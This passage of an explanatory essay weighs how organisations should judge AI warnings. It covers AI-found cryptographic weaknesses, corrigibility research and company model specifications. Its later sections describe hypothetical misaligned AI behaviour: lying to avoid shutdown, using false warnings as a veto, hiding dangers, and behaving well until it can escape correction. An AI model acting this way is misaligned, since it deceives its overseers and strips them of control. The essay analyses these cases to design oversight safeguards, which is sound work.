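where c is some constant. Older attacks get more expensive much faster as n increases. NIST's standards use n = 256, so log₂ n is 8 and the cost is 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large quantum computer might conceivably manage one day. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Both are consistent with the same kind of theorem, so a reader who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can't tell whether the attack is a disaster or a curiosity.

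Two weeks before publication, Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need much less computation than this and are already far out of reach. The standards also gain strength by raising the rank while n stays at 256, so the slower growth with n does not directly weaken them. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

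The panel expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will make it practical. Its estimate also depends partly on AI, because its members used AI models to help optimize the attack and calculate how much computing it would take. If those models missed a faster version, the panel could have missed it too.

Anthropic also reported that its researchers had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems built from less structured lattices. The panel counted this, along with new theorems supporting the less structured systems, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. But a failed search, like the silent alarm on the Titan, is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to find a real weakness. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood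 the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

The panel recommended that organizations keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Organizations that waited for certainty about the new attack would have stayed longer on the older systems, whose weakness is better known. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

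### A warning without its evidence

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, American officials announced a different set of discoveries but withheld the details. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that AI companies had told the government about findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The officials said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged operators of those networks to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography.

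On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or describe their methods, and they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Publishing an attack would help criminals and hostile governments before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. But the secrecy also leaves most cryptographers little better able than anyone else to judge the claim, though they could probably evaluate the evidence if they had it.

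Experts tried to work out from the NSA's wording what had been discovered. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for encryption and signatures, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He inferred this from which algorithms the NSA had told operators to look for and which it still allowed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, trusted Valsorda's judgment but was less sure. The NSA had already preferred larger curves and long keys in earlier guidance, so it might have published the same list without any new attack. By Goldman's formula, if the list was nearly as likely without a new attack as with one, it is only weak evidence of an attack.

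Outsiders could also judge the warning by its sources. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare said he had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". Eight large technology companies endorsed the official advice, but they may have been relying on the same briefings. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI are more persuasive, especially if both companies found the same weakness, though they did not say in their statement whether they had. AI companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models, so there is reason for some suspicion. But both say they are moving their own systems to the new cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. That is expensive, which suggests they believe the warning.

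Outsiders could test such a claim without learning the method. An independent cryptographer could create a pair of keys, publish only the public key and ask the companies to produce the secret one. If the attack takes too much computing power to run on a full-size curve, the cryptographer could use a smaller one, although a success would then show less about the curves people use. The companies' statement does not mention any such demonstration.

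Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that the people who understand the findings have had to promise secrecy, which leaves everyone else to work from rumors. He points out that NIST's stated confidence seems to cover only the published lattice research. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants a "first look" at the findings of any work that resumes. If the report is right, even fewer people may be able to check the next warning.

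Hurst argues that organizations should replace the old systems whoever is right, so nobody needs to settle the dispute. This is a strong argument for making the change, which organizations had been planning for years, but it does not establish how fast they should move. Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement could cost far more than a planned one and cause failures in important systems. A bank should accept that risk if it learns its encryption will fail next month, but it should test each change carefully if it has five years left. Banks cannot tell from the officials' statements which situation they are in.

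## 2015 to 2026: what the cases imply for an AI that warns and then obeys

An organization that wrongly dismisses the warnings about its encryption will simply go on using it. The environmental agency with the engineered microbe would make its mistake through the same AI that had warned against it. This is a serious objection to corrigible AI, which defers to its overseers. Things could go wrong in four steps:

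1. The AI correctly foresees that the microbe will destroy the fisheries.
2. It tells the agency so, honestly and in full.
3. The agency's scientists cannot follow the central argument and conclude that it is probably mistaken.
4. The AI releases the microbe, and does it very competently.

Obeying after the warning removes a protection that human organizations have. People who think a plan is dangerous can stall, resign or refuse to sign. OceanGate canceled its 2019 expedition after its director of engineering refused to approve it. Such resistance often fails, as Allan McDonald's did the night before the Challenger launch, but a fully corrigible AI would not resist at all.

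Max Harms, a co-author of *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, acknowledges that his own proposal still carries risks, including that an operator might misunderstand the AI's warning and go ahead anyway.

### Why defer to people who know less?

Soares and colleagues assume that programmers will probably get an advanced AI's goals at least slightly wrong. An AI with the wrong goals would normally resist correction, even if it knew that its programmers had meant something else, because keeping its current goals helps it achieve them. In the objection, the AI is right about the fisheries, but nobody knows how to build an AI that overrides people only when it is right. If the agency's AI prevails whenever it is confident, it will also prevail when its goals are faulty.

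Suppose an AI and its overseers disagree 100 times. In 95 cases the AI is right, and obeying the overseers does one unit of harm each time. In the other five its goals are faulty, and letting it prevail does 100 units of harm each time, because it uses the opportunity to escape correction for good. Always deferring to the overseers does 95 units of harm in total, while always letting the AI prevail does 500. With this 95-to-5 split, deference does less harm as long as a bad override is more than 19 times as harmful as a mistaken order.

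The case for deference therefore depends on people being able to recover from the mistaken orders that the AI carries out. Ruined fisheries might recover in decades, and the agency could still correct or replace its AI in the meantime. If a mistaken order would do as much permanent damage as a bad override, the same arithmetic favors letting the AI that is right 95% of the time override.

Paul Christiano (2017), an AI alignment researcher, used "corrigible" more broadly, for an AI that also helps people stay informed, avoid unpleasant surprises and make better decisions. By this standard, an AI that hands over four hundred impenetrable pages and then releases the microbe is only partly corrigible. Christiano expects an AI to learn this behavior fairly easily, since it is easier to predict that someone would object to being misled than to devise a deception. He also expects a roughly corrigible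 AI to help people make it more corrigible, which would give developers a wide margin for error.

But an AI can avoid misleading the agency and still fail to make itself understood. The margin for error may also be narrower than Christiano hoped. Harms once relied on the same idea but now thinks it makes the task look easier than it is, because a small change to an AI might greatly change how corrigible it is.

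Harms wants the AI to slow down until its overseers can really control what it does. In one of his stories, an AI notices that its ideas about medicine have become too complex for its owner to follow. It warns him that he may lose the ability to correct it, and offers to teach him some biology, write a book about its views and forget its more unusual beliefs. The microbe agency could similarly spend a month learning from its AI before deciding. Forgetting would be a mistake, though, if the warning rested on the beliefs that nobody could follow.

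Harms compares the problem to an adult trying to be corrigible to a preschooler. The child cannot check the adult's plans, so the adult mostly waits, explains and keeps the child's options open. That works only while decisions can wait. Harms thinks there is perhaps a 25% chance that people will need an AI to work faster, or on more complex problems, than a team of wise operators could check. According to Wilbin's interview with him, recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

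### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also wants models to be truthful about what they know and do, and about what they are unsure of.

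OpenAI had explained its reasons for deference in March, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when the outcome is controversial. OpenAI reasoned that if models obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

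It is less clear what a model following this guidance would do about the microbe. OpenAI also wants models to respect firm safety boundaries and account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. An AI that foresees dead rivers might refuse on those grounds, or it might accept that the decision belongs to the agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases. He considers the revised document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

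Anthropic gives its models more explicit permission to refuse. Under the constitution the company published for Claude in January 2026, the model may object openly and decline to help with something it considers seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it disagrees, and says it should not use deception or sabotage.

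So neither company describes an AI that warns and then always obeys. An AI that may refuse is less likely to carry out the agency's mistake, but it also has a partial veto. Its refusal delays the plan if the agency's staff can release the microbe themselves, and stops it if only the AI can do the work.

### How far the comparison with human experts holds

The human cases probably understate how hard it would be to understand a far more capable AI. When Markopolos patiently explained his mathematics at a whiteboard, an SEC official who had struggled with it came to understand it. The microbe agency's scientists could spend years on the argument and still be unable to judge it.

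An AI might also persuade people too easily. Boisjoly and Markopolos failed partly because they could not convince their listeners. A very capable AI might convince the agency whether or not it was right, since the skill that makes a true explanation clear can also make a false one seem clear. In the detective-story experiment, even generic rhetorical tricks shifted some verdicts. If talking to the AI leaves the agency's scientists feeling that they understand the danger, that feeling is weaker evidence than it would be after talking to a colleague.

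Decision-makers can usually see what a human expert stands to gain or lose. Thiokol earned money from launches and LeMessurier expected disclosure to ruin his career, so both had reasons to keep quiet, which made their warnings more credible. An AI has no career to lose, and its developers may not know its actual goals.

Soares and colleagues proved that an AI can have a reason to influence its overseers' decisions even if nobody gave it that goal. Suppose an AI's goals give it 100 points if it keeps running and 60 if people press its shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Its expected score is 80. If a reassuring lie would cut the chance of shutdown to 40% but reduce the score for running to 94, lying would still raise its expected score, because 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 60 = 80.4. If the AI valued shutdown more than running, it would instead have a reason to frighten people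 into pressing the button, which it might do with a false warning.

Soares and colleagues considered making both outcomes worth the same to the AI, so that it gains nothing by influencing the choice. An AI that is equally satisfied whether or not the agency releases the microbe has no reason to mislead anyone, but it also has no reason to warn the agency unless its goals separately reward that.

The number of warnings could also be a problem. Thiokol's last-minute objection should have stood out, because Mulloy could not recall another like it. An AI with a 10% false-alarm rate, like the better of the two sources compared at the start, would give 1,080 warnings about 10,000 plans. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to check the attack on weakened AES. At that pace, checking all 1,080 warnings would take one person about 180 years.

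Asking more copies of the AI would help only a little. Copies can make different random mistakes, as they did during the HAWK project, when one copy made an idea work after another had rejected it. But if training gave the AI a false belief about river ecology, or a hidden aim, every copy probably has it. Models from different companies may share some of these faults if they learned from much the same text.

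In other respects an AI is better placed than any engineer to explain a warning. Boisjoly had one evening, but an AI can answer questions for weeks, explain each step to each scientist separately and start again when someone gets lost. People can also ask it basic questions without risking embarrassment in front of a superior. However, the agency should put its questions to fresh copies that have no indication of which answer the agency wants, because persistent prompting alone seems to have changed the model's pessimistic assessment of the AES problem.

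The agency could also test the AI by giving it the records of old projects up to the day of the decision and seeing whether it warned. Famous disasters would be useless, since the AI has read how they ended. The tests would need unpublished cases, or fictional ones with known answers, and many projects that turned out to be safe. No one could have tested Thiokol's engineers on hundreds of boosters before deciding how much to trust their advice about Challenger.

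### Dangers that people have no concept for

Some dangers might be impossible to explain. Examples are hard to give because anyone who could describe one would already have the concepts needed to understand it. Conitzer avoids this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans who faithfully serve ants.

In one of his scenarios, the humans may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus spreads. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants recognize. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal drug because that is too far beyond what an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

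The first scenario is close to an AI that warns and then obeys. The second is like a rule that an AI may take only actions its overseers understand. Such a rule would prevent many strange and harmful actions, but it would also forbid the best response to some real dangers.

Conitzer focuses mainly on the opportunities the ants lose, but his scenarios leave more room for useful warnings than they may seem to. The humans could predict which colonies would collapse next, and ants that kept track of the predictions would find them accurate. The ants could then learn to leave when the humans told them to, without knowing what a fungus is. This works because ants can recognize a dead colony, just as the microbe agency can recognize dead fish. The agency would be in much more trouble if the AI warned of a kind of loss that nobody there could recognize even after it happened.

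Conitzer doubts that AI will stay close enough to human intelligence for people to keep contributing usefully to decisions, with enough effort and help. He sees no good reason to think that human intelligence is close to a limit, and he notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But people can sometimes act sensibly on a theory that they do not intuitively understand. Engineers have built reliable electronics on quantum physics for decades because they could test its predictions.

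### Rules to settle before the warning

An agency can assign the burden of proof before it hears from the AI. It might require anyone who wants to release a self-replicating organism to show that the chance of serious harm is below 1%, and let cheap, reversible projects go ahead unless someone shows that they are dangerous. NASA and Thiokol had no written rule of this kind for cold weather, so the burden of proof could shift from one side to the other in a single evening.

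Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses Challenger to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. He argues that unequal burdens of proof are justified when one kind of error is worse than the other. Courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, while emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending a heart-attack patient home.

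Price's principle has a weakness when the warning comes from a source that might exaggerate. Suppose canceling the release would cost $10 million. If the AI warns of $500 million in damage, the agency should cancel when the probability of that damage is above 2%. If the AI warns of $50 billion, the threshold falls to 0.02%. An AI that wanted to stop the release could therefore do so by describing a bigger disaster instead of offering better evidence. The agency can partly prevent this by having other people estimate the worst plausible loss for each type of project in advance.

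A burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for the risk from AI that might wipe out humanity. No feasible number of trials could show that a new technology is that safe. Its supporters would have to rely on a theoretical argument, which decision-makers might be no more able to evaluate than the original warning.

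Another rule would make every serious warning trigger a fixed delay, say 30 days, without anyone having to be convinced first. With a delay of two days, Challenger would have launched in much warmer weather. The agency can still release the microbe next month if the warning turns out to be wrong, but it cannot recover the microbe once it is in a river. If p is the chance that the warning is true, r the chance that someone will confirm it during the delay, and L the loss that would then be avoided, the delay is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than the cost of delaying. At p = 8%, r = 25% and L = $500 million, the 30-day delay is worth up to $10 million.

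If r is close to zero, the delay only postpones the same uninformed decision. Someone therefore has to know what to investigate during those 30 days. An AI that could renew its warning every month could turn a short delay into a permanent ban, so a second delay should require new evidence that people can check.

Waiting can also be dangerous. Sencer feared that a pandemic would spread faster than a stockpiled vaccine could be distributed. Harms gives the example of a spaceship's AI that is ordered to shut down while repairing the life-support system. Obeying at once might kill the crew, so the AI should point this out and offer to finish the repair first. Going ahead is sometimes easier to undo than waiting, so an agency that adopts automatic delays should compare the two for each type of project.

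### Ways to test a warning

The SEC could have tested Markopolos's claim by comparing two numbers. An agency could require its AI to include a similarly simple test with each warning, by naming something that people could soon observe if the danger is real but probably not otherwise. For the microbe, the AI might predict that oxygen in a tank of river water will fall below a stated level within ten days. Technicians could run this test without understanding any of the four hundred pages.

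Suppose the AI's warnings are right 8.3% of the time, as in the example with 1,080 warnings, and canceling makes sense when the probability of danger is above 2%. Suppose also that the tank test shows the predicted fall in oxygen for 90% of dangerous microbes and 5% of safe ones. If the oxygen falls, the probability of danger rises to about 62%. If it doesn't, the probability drops to about 0.9%, so the agency can go ahead. The test can therefore change the agency's decision without its scientists having to learn more microbiology.

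Because the AI chooses the test, it could deceive the agency by picking one that will come out as predicted whether or not its warning is right. For example, oxygen might fall in any sealed tank. The agency's staff should add a second tank without the microbe, and ask another AI what result it would expect from a harmless microbe. Some dangers also leave no early sign, or appear only on a large scale. A tank may be a poor guide to a river, just as small pieces of debris were a poor guide to the effect of the large block of foam that hit Columbia.

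A second AI that argues for the release could point out errors that the agency's scientists would miss. The debate experiments suggest that this would help somewhat, but probably not enough to settle a high-stakes decision. The second AI should be a different model, since a copy might share the first AI's errors.

The advocate could be more useful if the agency asked both AIs to find a test for which they predict different results. The scientists would then have to judge an experiment instead of two arguments. This would fail if the two AIs had the same hidden goal, since they could agree not to propose the most revealing test.

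Scoring the AI's forecasts would help the agency judge all later warnings. The agency could ask for probabilities on hundreds of ordinary questions, such as whether a pump will fail this month, and record what happens. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that gives a 10% chance of failure scores 0.01 if the pump keeps working and 0.81 if it fails. A lower average over many forecasts is better. The CDC's advisers could not build such a record because they kept their probabilities to themselves.

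Planting plans with known answers would also let the agency measure the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, the AI would have only about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 59 safe plans. The agency would need 299 safe plans to rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence.

These scores would be least informative for the warnings that matter most. If the agency heeds a warning about the microbe, it never learns what would have happened in the river. Skill at predicting pump failures may not carry over to predicting ecological collapse. Soares and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI with bad aims could behave perfectly until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then, its record would look just like an honest AI's.

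### A route past the middle levels

The Challenger warning stopped two levels below the people who could have called off the launch. Boeing's engineers discussed the weakness in MCAS without telling the chief project engineer. McCormack's three-minute summary of the foam analysis shows how much even a helpful intermediary can leave out. An agency could prevent similar failures by sending the AI's most serious warnings directly to the agency's director, in the AI's own words.

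Directors usually know less about the subject than the staff they would be bypassing, and one person cannot read 1,080 warnings. The agency would need a strict rule for which warnings reach the director, for example only those about permanent harm on which the AI and the staff still disagree after trying to resolve the dispute. A direct route would also give an unusually persuasive AI regular access to the most powerful person in the organization. The director should therefore get the staff's written reply with each warning, and the staff should be able to use the same route when they think the AI has missed a danger.

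### The veto dilemma

If the agency gives up on judging the AI's warnings and heeds them all, the AI has a veto. A misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) can use that veto for its own purposes. Although a veto only blocks options, it can determine what the agency does. For example, if the agency has ten ways to clean its rivers, an AI that prefers one of them can get it chosen by warning about the other nine.

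If the agency instead judges each warning only on its content, a misaligned AI cannot get its way just by warning. But the agency is then limited by what its own scientists can follow. If they find the true argument against the release unconvincing, the agency will go ahead, so it gets little benefit from an adviser that knows more than they do.

The agency can do better by treating a warning as evidence and asking how likely the AI would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose 1% of plans are dangerous. An honest AI warns about 90% of dangerous plans and 1% of safe ones, while a misaligned AI warns about this plan whether or not it is dangerous.

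| Chance that the AI is honest | Probability of danger after its warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 48% |
| 99% | 31% |
| 90% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 1.9% |

Even a small suspicion about the AI's aims greatly weakens its warning. Making the AI more skillful would hardly help, because nearly all the false alarms come from the misaligned version. If the honest version never made a mistake, the 7.8% in the third row would rise only to 9.2%. Better evidence about the AI's aims would help much more. If it raised the chance that the AI is honest from 90% to 99%, the figure would rise to 31%.

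How much overseers should suspect an AI's warning also depends on the plan it warns about. A misaligned AI may have no reason to lie about a microbe, but by Soares and colleagues' reasoning it would have a strong reason to lie about plans to inspect, retrain or replace it. Overseers should still listen to warnings about such plans, since the spaceship example shows that these warnings can be right, but they should never let the AI veto its own correction.

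For other plans, an organization could let the AI impose a limited number of delays without having to convince anyone. Suppose the limit is 12 a year and each delay does a thousandth as much harm as a disaster. A misaligned AI's delays would then do at most 1.2% as much harm per year as one disaster, provided that none of them blocks something urgent. An honest AI would save its delays for the plans it rated most dangerous, and its overseers could use the time to run the checks it suggested.

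Checks and delays would do little against a permanent danger that gives no early sign, resembles nothing in the AI's record and requires a decision today. The agency would have to act on its best estimate of how trustworthy the AI is. At a threshold of 2%, it should cancel the plan if it thinks the AI is 90% likely to be honest, but go ahead if it thinks only 50%. The scientists could disagree about how likely the AI is to be honest as much as they disagreed about the microbe.

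A misaligned AI that wanted the microbe released could also never mention the fisheries, which would be easier than arguing for the release. Rules for handling warnings don't help if the AI gives no warning. The agency would need others, such as its own scientists or an AI from a different developer, to look for dangers even when its usual adviser reports none.
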